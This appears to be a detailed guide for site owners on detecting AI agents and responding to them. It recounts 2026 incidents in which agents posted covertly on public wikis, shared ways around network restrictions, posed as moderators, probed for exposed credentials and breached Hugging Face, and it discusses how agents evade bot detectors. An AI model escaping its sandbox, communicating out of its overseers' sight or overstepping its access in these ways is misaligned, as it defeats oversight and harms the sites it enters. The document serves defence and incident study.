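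Such deception seems to be rare so far. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to a visitor using an AI agent's name with what they sent to an otherwise identical visitor using Chrome's name. Four sites sent the AI visitor extra text addressed to AI systems. Three of these cases involved documentation, and in the fourth, a major news publisher added a bank's sponsored text. However, the study examined only text, and nearly all its visits used agents' names without proof of identity, so it could have missed sites that mislead only verified agents.

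Zychlinski recommends cataloguing agents' fingerprints, and also having agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with people. Honest and malicious sites could both use the catalogue, and both would find it harder to recognise agents that blended in. Publishing a fingerprint adds little risk for an agent that already declares its name, but more for one that runs in its user's browser and would otherwise pass for the user.

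*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* proposes a remedy that doesn't require agents to always hide what they are. The company behind an assistant would fetch each page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appeared only in the agent's copy. This would protect users from some deception, but even an honest company would have to make some visits without identifying its agent.

### What a responsible release states

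Anyone who releases a detector or a list of indicators should state:

- **The agents tested**, with their version numbers if they have them, and which of them the detector had already seen in training.
- **The date of the tests**, so that users know which updates the results don't cover.
- **The false positive rate**, with the number of people and harmless agents behind it. Drosera, cside and Fingerprint all present their tools without one.
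- **Known failures**, such as Drosera's admission that it labels people who turn off scripts as automated.
- **A route for appeals.** Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found that about 15% of 10,000 popular sites blocked a headless browser of a kind that researchers use to study privacy and security, and that most of the blocks in their study came from bot detection. A visitor who has been blocked by mistake needs a way to reach a person without passing the same detector again.

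## Searching the public web for traces of past activity

Outsiders can rarely read a site's logs, but some sites publicly display what visitors write. A wiki, a website that visitors can edit, usually keeps a public edit history. In 2026 a small team used such a history to find thousands of messages that AI agents had left on a German wiki for programmers.

Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues published the case on 4 September 2026 in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Their best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task that involved looking up facts online. The agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it. They got around that restriction and shared answers on the wiki, which made them rogue even though their task was harmless.

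### Working out where to look

The search began after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The team tried several ways to find out whether agents had left traces elsewhere. One was to work out where an agent with read-only access could leave a message. Most modern sites would not allow this, which narrowed the search to unusual or very old software.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes the team's account of this step. The researchers asked the language model Kimi K3 what categories of software such an agent might be able to write to, and its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then used a script to ask about each category in more detail. The second wiki program Kimi listed was UseModWiki, whose version 1.0 came out in 2003. The German wiki appears to run on a related program. Mowshowitz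 (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, says the researchers asked Sol, an OpenAI model, but the team's account names Kimi.

A language model suits this step because the researchers lose only an hour or so checking if it suggests a program that no agent could have written to. Omissions are more serious, because nobody will look at the sites that use a program missing from the list.

The researchers next checked sites running the listed software for odd edits. The German wiki, DSE wiki, was an easy case. It is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade. In one week of June 2026, agents edited it about 13,000 times, or once every 47 seconds. On a busy wiki, that many edits might not have stood out, and the researchers would have had to read them to notice anything strange.

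The team then dated and grouped the material. They rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, removed personal information, and left out edits by ordinary people, except for moderators' deletions. Anyone can browse the result by day, page or agent name, or download it. Willison converted the download into a database that others can search.

The agents' page names show how the grouping can work. Three of the pages were called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive" and "AIHWPBSSequenceCollab". Data USA is a website of American statistics, and AIHW is the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The first two pages share a data source, and the first and third share the word "Sequence", which fits the agents' task. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, with a pause after the first and very little time for the later ones. On the cashiers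 page, agents believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, and then a pause of 43 minutes and 30 seconds. An agent that learned the later questions from another agent could use the pause to prepare.

### The timeline

The table combines the team's timeline with Willison's summary.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first succeed in posting on DSE wiki, beginning with lists of links |
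| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents start to address messages to each other |
| 19 June | An agent sees pages disappearing in alphabetical order and saves a copy under a name beginning with "ZZZ", to delay its deletion |
| 20 June | An agent shares a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claims to have used it |
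| 21 June | Network addresses connected with OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The agents stop abruptly, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days |
| 26 June | 33 addresses connected with OpenAI visit the wiki |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits, on a different topic |

It was reasonable for the moderator to take the early posts for spam. Spammers have filled neglected wikis with links for decades, and strangers with odd names were now doing the same. Spam links usually lead to a shop or a scam, whereas these led to material the agents needed for their tasks. By the middle of June the posts were easier to tell from spam because they contained questions, answers and warnings about deletions, but a volunteer clearing hundreds of pages has little reason to read them closely.

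The agents also posed as moderators, so an investigator can't assume that a person wrote a notice on the wiki just because a moderator's name is on it.

### Two different counts

News reports and the team's own website give different totals for the agents' activity. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits on DSE wiki.

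The two figures are compatible. DSE wiki is one of several wikis on the same German site, and the team says most, but not all, of the activity took place there. The remaining 3,000 or so posts were probably on other wikis.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the posts on DSE wiki came from agents with 3,700 different names, which they had given themselves. That is about four edits per name. The true number of agents might be well above or below 3,700, because one agent could have used several names and two agents could have chosen the same one.

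### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

Agents on the wiki identified themselves as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can type a company's name into a wiki and agents in the honeypot experiments often gave false names. Thousands of posts with consistent details of the same task would be harder to fake, but someone running many agents could have given them all the same false story.

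The IP addresses the agents posted from were even less useful. Some belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, and others to the cloud companies Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean, which rent machines to almost anyone.

Records of visits to the wiki are better evidence, because an outsider can't easily browse from a company's own network. DSE wiki publishes its visitors' network addresses, which few sites do, so the team could see that visits from addresses connected with OpenAI began on 21 June. But a visit shows interest, not control, since security staff might look at a wiki simply because agents there were using their company's name.

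The agents had been posting almost every day for a month, and they stopped the day after the first of those visits. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably intervened, though the public record can't rule out that the task ended that day by coincidence.

Axios reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki, which settled the question. The acknowledgement is the strongest evidence of the three because OpenAI can compare the posts with its own records of what the agents did. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, the company disputed that the activity was hacking and said it had not reviewed the research before publication, but neither objection concerns whose agents they were.

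There is still a dispute about when OpenAI knew. Mowshowitz argues from the June visits that it knew before its agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. Willison quotes a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which would mean they learned of it in the summer, but not necessarily in June. Both accounts can be true if the employees who visited in June did not tell senior staff what they had found. Visits from 33 addresses in one day suggest more than idle curiosity, but the addresses don't show who was reading or whom they told.

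The wiki publishes visitors' addresses, so anyone who opens the original pages, including an investigator, adds their own address to the public record. The team warns readers about this and hosts a separate copy of the posts.

### How volunteers widened the search

Once the team published its data, other people could search for the same agents elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. Axios reports that he was sharing new sites within a few hours.

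He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By 10 September the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been confirmed by anyone outside the group.

Von Arx and colleagues added ten sites to their report, and Fortune (2026) counted at least 12 new ones on 9 September. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some sites twice. Byrd told Fortune that the new findings included activity from before and after the period the original report covered.

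The rarer a name or phrase is, the more strongly a match suggests a common author. "Test link" could appear on any wiki, since people have always written it, but two pages called "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive" are very unlikely to have unrelated authors. A careful volunteer would start with the rarest strings, then check whether the date and subject also fit.

Searching this way is biased towards agents that resemble the ones already found. It would miss agents with ordinary names, or agents that wrote in another style because they had a different task. The original team instead asked which sites an agent could write to, which is slower but doesn't require knowing how the agents write.

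### Traces in a public scanning service

By early October, at least six investigations, including the original, had reported traces of rogue agents on public sites. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed. It examined urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses, checks them for malicious content and publishes many of the results. Agents had used the service to get past limits on their own access, so the addresses they were trying to reach ended up in its public records.

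The researchers, several of them from Transluce, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They found attempts to break into three public data providers: Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three attempts were small, and the researchers saw no sign that any succeeded.

The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the German wiki through shared targets, tactics and timing. The scanning service's records place the Australian attempt on 20 and 21 June, and on 21 June an agent calling itself ResearchHelperY posted on DSE wiki, asking for prescription figures from the same institute. This match is persuasive because two unrelated services, with independent timestamps, recorded agents seeking the same data at the same time. The number of scans of one type, which had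 appeared thousands of times in the records, also fell sharply on the day the agents stopped posting on the wiki.

Von Arx and colleagues' timeline begins on 11 May, but Cable and colleagues found clear signs of agents in the records from 6 March, when one was trying to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and changed its approach after each failure. They also found bursts of simpler requests in November 2025, for figures on theme parks and Thai government data, but are less sure that those came from the same agents. Similar activity continued until at least 16 September, a week before Cable and colleagues published.

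Another of the six concerned RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Cable and colleagues date that activity from 5 May to 18 June, so it began before the first known attempt to edit a wiki.

### Asymmetric Security's 55 organisations

Asymmetric Security, a start-up that investigates computer break-ins, carried out the widest search. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work over one weekend, using only public data, on agents that had targeted the Australian government and others between March and September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigators found 55 targeted websites. These included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency, the Mayo Clinic and the FBI's crime-statistics service.

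Most of the data the agents collected was public. But the investigators also found that agents had tried to find exposed configuration files, which can contain passwords, and had opened accounts using temporary email addresses. In some cases the agents had reached staging environments, the test versions of websites that developers use before a change goes live.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating, and that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks" using publicly available information. This is compatible with Asymmetric's findings, because its list of 55 websites counts every site that agents targeted, whether they downloaded a public table or got into a staging environment. But OpenAI described only "much" of the activity as routine, and looking for other people's configuration files isn't a routine part of researching trade figures.

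No outside expert had confirmed the findings when Smalley wrote about them on 1 October. She also notes that the investigators gave little detail about how they reached their conclusions. Their report reproduces ResearchHelperY's message from the German wiki dataset, so their evidence partly overlaps with earlier work. Agreement between two investigations is weaker confirmation when both rely on the same posts.

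Majid and colleagues say that the agents' methods left some records erased or inaccessible, so public data can't rule out that the agents reached sensitive information. Pippa Thompson, one of Asymmetric's founders, suggested to the Financial Times that the agents might have chosen their tools to cover their tracks. That is possible, but temporary email services routinely delete messages, so an agent that picked one because it was free and quick would leave the same gap.

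OpenAI could search more widely, because it has records of what its agents did on sites that publish nothing. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". That is almost twice Asymmetric's figure, though OpenAI and Asymmetric may have used different criteria for including an organisation. By then OpenAI had also promised a framework for disclosing such incidents.

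### A site owner searches its own records

The public reports prompted some site owners to check their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced its results on 5 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation found that agents had edited its wikis without approval and had tried unsuccessfully to exploit its note-taking tool. It thinks the agents' heavy traffic may have contributed to the partial failure of one service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

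Wikimedia's wikis have public edit histories, so an outsider could have found some of the edits, although none were on pages that general readers would see. Linking automated traffic to an outage normally requires the site owner's private records. Even with such records, the foundation says only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, which only OpenAI could confirm.

The foundation also concentrated on agents run by OpenAI, which makes sense given the earlier reports. But if every investigator does the same, most of the cases they find will involve OpenAI's agents. The number of cases linked to each company is therefore weak evidence of which company's agents overstep most often.

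### What a public search misses

Investigators can find only what agents wrote in public that is still online. DSE wiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki the agents used keeps only those longer than 100. Some deleted pages therefore cannot be recovered, and short messages such as "done" or "try again" are the most likely to be missing. Cable and colleagues face a similar gap because the scanning service also allows private scans, which could include a successful break-in.

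The agents on the German wiki were easy to find partly because they wrote so much in a place where nobody else did. Agents that exchanged a few short messages on a busy forum, or used a channel that requires a login, would probably have escaped all these searches. Nobody can use the cases that investigators have found to estimate how many they missed.

The public record also lacks the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI holds. Von Arx and colleagues can't tell whether the task was part of training or testing. It is unclear how so many agents settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. Cable and colleagues say that the growing sophistication of the scans is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. OpenAI could test both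 suggestions by checking whether agents tried the wiki before anything in their task or searches had led them to it.

Imitators are a growing problem because, since 4 September, anyone has been able to copy the agents' names and phrases, either as a joke or by telling an agent to join in. *The 2026 wiki swarm*, an anonymous page on a site for AI agents, reports that agents from other cloud providers began using the same message boards after the disclosure. The page is weak evidence, but an agent that had read the news coverage could easily do this.

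A post's date can help rule out imitation. If a wiki's own history dates a post to May or June, the post can't be an imitation of a report published in September, although its author could have copied the German wiki directly, since it was public all along. For a post from October, a matching name is no longer enough. The investigator needs evidence an imitator could not have taken from the published data, such as a match with a site owner's private logs or confirmation from the company that ran the agent.

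## Deploying detection and responding to an alarm

The Wikimedia Foundation searched its records only after others had reported OpenAI's agents elsewhere. To notice and respond to an agent while it is still active, a site owner has to run detection on live traffic and decide in advance what to do about an alarm.

### Recording before blocking

A new detector should at first only label the visits it would have blocked, and let them through. After a few weeks, the site's owner reads the labelled visits to see whom the detector would have turned away.

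Suppose a museum's website receives 56,000 visits in four weeks and the detector flags 140 of them. Staff review all 140 and find 96 AI assistants checking opening hours, 31 people with unusual browsers, and 13 visitors that tried the staff login or requested backup files. Blocking all 140 would have turned away 127 harmless visitors to stop 13 harmful ones. But all 13 requested pages that the public doesn't need, so the museum can protect those pages and leave the rest of the site unchanged.

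The trial should include a busy period, such as the day tickets go on sale, because harmless traffic also varies. The trial won't show how many harmful agents the detector missed, so the museum also needs to test the detector with agents of its own.

An attack may come during the trial, so the owner should leave existing defences on. Canary credentials don't need a recording period, since hardly anyone has an honest reason to log in with them.

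### Graded responses

The mildest response is to slow the visitor down by accepting only a certain number of requests a minute. The server answers the rest with code 429 ("too many requests") and can include a time to wait. This works well against agents that fetch one page thousands of times, but it doesn't prevent harm that takes a single request, such as the false homicide tip.

A language model can read an error page, so a site that refuses an agent's request can use the page to state the rule in plain words and give a contact address. An agent that has misjudged what it may do might then stop, and its operator might later find the message in the run's logs. There seems to be no published figure for how often agents comply. If an agent carries on after reading the rule, that is better evidence of misbehaviour than its first request was.

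A stronger response is to make the visitor pass a challenge before continuing. CAPTCHAs are a poor choice, since some agents already get past them. The owner can instead ask the customer to confirm an order by email or phone, a request that an honest assistant can pass to its user. But agents have opened accounts with temporary email addresses, so a confirmed address doesn't prove that a person is involved. The owner also needs to offer another way to continue for people who can't complete the challenge.

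A site can restrict writing by letting a suspicious visitor read pages but holding anything it submits until someone reviews it. This is probably the best first step for most small sites, because a false alarm delays an honest visitor rather than blocking them, and a harmful submission doesn't reach the public or trigger further action. Reviewing submissions takes staff time, and if nobody does it, legitimate submissions are never released.

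Blocking should be as narrow as the evidence allows. If an agent is using a stolen key, the site owner can cancel the key and tell its rightful holder. The next choice is to block an account or session. A block on a network address should have an end date, since addresses get reassigned. After any block, the site owner should watch the rest of the site in case the agent tries another route.

These steps suit a visitor that has not yet broken in. Once an intruder controls an account or a server, slowing it down only prolongs the intrusion, so the owner should disconnect the affected system instead.

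### Keeping the evidence

Repairing a system can destroy evidence of what happened, so before making any change that can wait, the owner should copy the log lines (with their time zone), the text of every submission, the account records and any signature headers. They should store the copy on a separate machine, because an intruder who controls the web server may be able to edit its logs.

How long a site needs to keep logs depends on how late it may learn of an incident. The Philadelphia police and the Australian officials were each notified almost three months after the incident. A site that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no records from the time of either incident to check against the notice. In another late discovery, described in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, investigators found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face tokens on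 13 and 26 May, about two months before the breach.

Six months is a sensible minimum for keeping logs of logins and of requests that write data. Logs contain personal data, so a site owner may want to delete records of ordinary read requests sooner.

### Contacting whoever runs the agent

If the agent signed its requests, the site owner can write to the agent's host. Without a signature, writing to any company the agent named is still worthwhile, because the company can check whether the agent was its own.

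A useful message gives exact times, network addresses and pages, and quotes an unusual phrase from what the agent submitted. A developer can search its transcripts for that phrase much more easily than for "suspicious activity in June". The owner should ask the company to stop the run, preserve its records and explain what has happened to any data the agent took.

If the agent's operator may be malicious, it is safer to contact the model's developer or the company that rents out the machine the agent runs on, and to go to the police if the agent broke into the site.

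### What different owners can afford

A volunteer-run wiki with no money and nobody on duty at night can still count edits. On the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used, a free script could have switched the site to read-only after 20 edits in a day and emailed the administrator. This would have stopped most of the agents' posts. A false alarm would have done little harm, since people rarely edited that wiki. A busier wiki could hold edits from new accounts for approval, but it would lose some newcomers who dislike waiting.

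A company can usually pay for a detector, longer log storage and somebody to answer alarms. A small firm may do better to arrange help from an incident-response company in advance and give one employee written authority to take its website offline at any hour. Without that authority, the employee has to find a manager while the attack continues.

A government agency often has more staff but less freedom to block people, because someone who needs a visa can't go elsewhere as a shop's customer can. The agency can instead put doubtful applications in a slower queue and keep a telephone or paper route open. Agencies vary a great deal, and a small town's police department may have no more technical help than the wiki.

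### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had more resources than most sites when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

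According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring raised the alarm. A language model sorts through records from the company's security systems to separate likely attacks from everyday noise, and the correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. By then the agents had collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

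Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their access, and rebuilt the machines they had compromised. SANS, which trains security staff, estimates that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face also cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

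One of Hugging Face's later improvements was an alerting system that reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The company doesn't say how long the first alarm went unanswered, but the change suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

The investigators used their own AI agents to read more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen passwords in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. A museum is unlikely to own the hardware to run one, so it would have to ask whether its incident-response company has a tested model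 ready.

### When OpenAI recognised its own agents

Published accounts give different dates for the attack and for OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face. The table shows the sequence that best fits the evidence.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in OpenAI's tests reach the public internet |
| 9 | The first action that Hugging Face later recovered takes place, on a third party's system |
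| 11–13 | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An alarm at OpenAI reveals unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its part publicly |

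The attack's length depends on whether one counts from the first action, which happened outside Hugging Face, or from the attack's entry into the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, which matches the four days that SANS reports. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, includes an extract from Hugging Face's account that puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July.

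*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July as the date of OpenAI's first contact, based on a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement. The written report is the better source because the company had more time to check it. Whichever date is correct, OpenAI made contact before it identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July.

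OpenAI connected the alarm of 19 July to the intrusion at Hugging Face through credentials. While investigating the alarm, it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored with another company. When it asked Hugging Face to replace them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because it knew an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI machine name and the same storage account in its own investigation.

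Both companies needed good records to make that match. If Hugging Face had wiped its machines without listing the stolen credentials, it might have mistaken OpenAI's question for a routine warning. Hugging Face's containment protected only Hugging Face. The test that had produced the attack was still running at OpenAI on 19 July, and only OpenAI could stop it.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Its monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty traced it to agents in the same kind of test, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests two days later, before the people leading incident response had understood why the agents' message board mattered. An owner can waste the time gained by an alarm if the person who responds doesn't know what would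 justify stopping.

Hugging Face's public account also changed. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first notice reported access to limited internal data and left open the effect on customers. A reconstruction on 27 July added findings about customers' content, and later edits corrected the campaign's length and the role of a third party. Dubach thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty, because customers could start replacing their keys on 16 July instead of waiting until the company was sure of everything.

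### What CISA tells defenders to do

CISA's alert of 30 November on ARTEX and similar programs contains three groups of actions. Organisations should first reduce what an attacker can reach:

- take systems off the public internet where possible, and install security updates promptly
- require a login method that a fake website can't capture, such as a physical security key
- give each account and program only the permissions it needs
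- divide the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily enter another

The second group concerns detection. Organisations should watch for the signs described earlier, send their logs to a separate central system, and protect those logs from tampering.

The third group prepares people to respond. CISA wants organisations to rehearse their response to incidents such as stolen identities and exposed passwords, and to practise collecting disk images and copies of memory. It also wants them to name who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and tested beforehand. Zurier reports that the FBI's director promoted the bureau's six-step programme, Countershift, the next day.

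Most of this is ordinary security advice, which follows from CISA's view that agents speed up familiar attacks. That speed makes it more important to approve containment steps in advance, because an intruder may finish before an organisation can meet to decide whether to disconnect a server.

A volunteer can't follow the whole list, but could make a good start without a security team by installing updates, closing unused accounts and copying the logs elsewhere each night.

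### Ten practices for organisations that run agents

CISA also wrote guidance for AI developers with NIST (the US standards institute) and the NSA (an intelligence agency that also works on computer security). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) came out in October and recommends ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models.

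| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly |

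Under the first practice, the agencies recommend telling agents the limits of their task, restricting their internet access to approved destinations where possible, and building a quick way to stop them. An approved list would have kept Anthropic's agents away from the real visa form. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup. The second practice includes drills, a severity scale for incidents, and a channel for outsiders to report them.

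Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes has a commercial interest in this complaint, as an employee of a security company, because such companies sell help to victims. That is no reason to dismiss the complaint, since anyone can check it against the guidance.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the ten practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, and say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) likewise describes guidance for agents on long tasks with little supervision, particularly unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. None of the ten practices is a task for the owner of a website that such an agent has entered.

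The definition of an incident is also narrower than a victim might expect. It covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. If planted text on a hostile web page makes an agent attack somebody else's site, the agencies count the attack as instructed, so it isn't primarily an incident of this kind, even though the site's owner suffers the same damage as if the agent had acted without instruction.

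But victims would benefit if developers followed the advice. A reporting channel for outsiders would give site owners somewhere to send log lines, and the eighth practice specifically addresses affected parties. Stopping agents at the source also protects sites that would never have noticed them. Site owners also have CISA's November alert, but it covers malicious agents and doesn't explain how to get answers from the developer of a rogue one. The objection is strongest on enforcement, because a victim can't require a developer to follow a voluntary practice.

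### Hearing about an incident from the developer

Some incidents, such as the false homicide tip, leave almost no sign that a site owner could notice. Site owners then depend on the agent's developer to review its transcripts, recognise the site and notify the owner.

A developer's message to a website owner can also fail. An unexpected email saying that an AI company's agent has entered the owner's website looks very much like a scam, and the notice to the Philadelphia police went to spam. A developer should also use a second channel, such as a phone call, and give enough detail for the owner to find the visit. An owner who receives such an email should check the times against the logs and contact the company through its official website, not through a link in the message.

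Site owners can make themselves easier to reach by publishing a security contact in a text file called security.txt, a widely used convention. The address should belong to a mailbox that somebody checks, including its spam folder.

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September 2026, and that month it promised to produce a framework for disclosing such incidents. According to its technical report, it also plans to centralise and strengthen its incident response.

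How much a framework like this helps a site depends on when the notification deadline starts to run. Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its logs 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police nine days later. A promise to notify victims within three days of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days, because most of the delay came from not searching the logs sooner. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a careless developer a small advantage over one that searches its records every week.

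### Whether a developer has to tell the site

Two US states have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report to the state.

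Neither law requires the developer to tell the owner of an affected website. California's definition would also leave out most incidents on ordinary sites, because it mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Twenty incomplete visa applications would clearly not qualify. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify, since the agents escaped their developer's controls but injured nobody.

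The October practices recommend coordinating with affected parties but do not require it, CISA addressed its alert to defenders, and OpenAI's framework is the company's promise about its own conduct. So none of these measures gives a site owner a legal right to hear from the developer, although a contract between the two might.

Ordinary data-breach laws can make a website owner's position worse. In the United States, they generally require the organisation that held the data to warn the people affected. If a rogue agent copies customers' records from a website, the owner may have to notify every customer, while the agent's developer may have no duty to notify the owner, even if it knows about the copying.

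## How detection fares against agents that adapt

A detector that does well in its trial month may catch very little half a year later. Suppose a shop's detector flagged 40 agents a day in spring but flags only four a day in autumn. Fewer malicious agents may be visiting, or more may be evading the detector, and the owner can't tell which from the number of alarms. The owner can find out by sending test agents to the site every month, including both the spring versions and current ones. If the detector still flags the spring versions but misses the current ones, the agents have changed in ways that evade it.

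### Three causes of decay

An agent's fingerprint can change when its developer updates the product for reasons unrelated to detection, as ChatGPT Agent's did while Wang and colleagues were studying it. The wording of a task can also change the fingerprint. Claude for Chrome normally fills a text box directly, but it switched to pressing keys when the researchers asked for keystrokes. The keystrokes were less than a millisecond apart, which is too fast for a person, but a rule that looked for text appearing without key presses would have missed the agent.

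A detector may also depend too heavily on the computers in its training data. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the browser data from that study. Its AUROC was 0.98 on unfamiliar browser set-ups but only 0.62 on unfamiliar computers (guessing would score 0.5). Such a detector could misclassify a customer with a new laptop as easily as an updated agent.

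Some operators make their agents resemble people. Fayolle and colleagues found mechanisms for avoiding detection in every open-source agent they studied, and two of the products advertise that they can get past bot detection. An operator therefore needs no special skill to disguise an agent. An operator may have a harmless motive, such as wanting to use a shopping assistant on a site that blocks all bots.

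Agents can also discover for themselves what gets them blocked. One on the German wiki chose a page name that would delay deletion, and the self-described agent that wrote to Schneier had picked out the application forms with instructions for bots. What an agent learns is normally lost when its run ends, unless it leaves notes for others. Training could also make such lessons permanent. If a developer rewards finished tasks, blocked attempts earn nothing, so training may favour behaviour that sites let through, even if nobody intended it to. This is a guess, and only developers have the records to check it.

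How to repair a detector depends on why the agents' behaviour changed. After a software update, all of a product's visits change at about the same time, and the site owner can retrain the detector on new examples. When operators imitate one another, the change spreads from one to the next, and retraining may help less. An agent that learns during a visit leaves its first attempt, the refusal and the altered second attempt in the same log.

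The owner also controls how much such an agent can learn. The owner can state the rule on an error page without naming the signal that triggered the refusal. Naming the signal would show a determined agent what to change.

### Detectors tested against imitation

Disguised bots were a problem before AI agents became common. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) reports on 507,080 requests that 20 bot services sent to a decoy site in late 2023. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, caught 55% and 47% of these requests, respectively.

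In 2026 Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to separate people from ordinary bots, then tested them on 1,025 visits by an agent running on Claude. Three of the detectors misclassified between 30% and 39% of the visits as human. The agent wasn't disguising itself, but the detectors had no agents in their training data. When the researchers added agents as a third category, the retrained detectors identified all the agent visits.

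The researchers then tested four increasingly close imitations of how people move a pointer. The retrained detectors caught all 1,274 visits that used these imitations, although the training data contained none. The detectors were recognising traces of the automation tool that controlled the browser, and those traces remained however human the pointer movement looked. Detection didn't depend on the pauses while the model processes, which the researchers had expected to give agents away. Every agent in the experiment used the same tool and model, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch agents that use other software.

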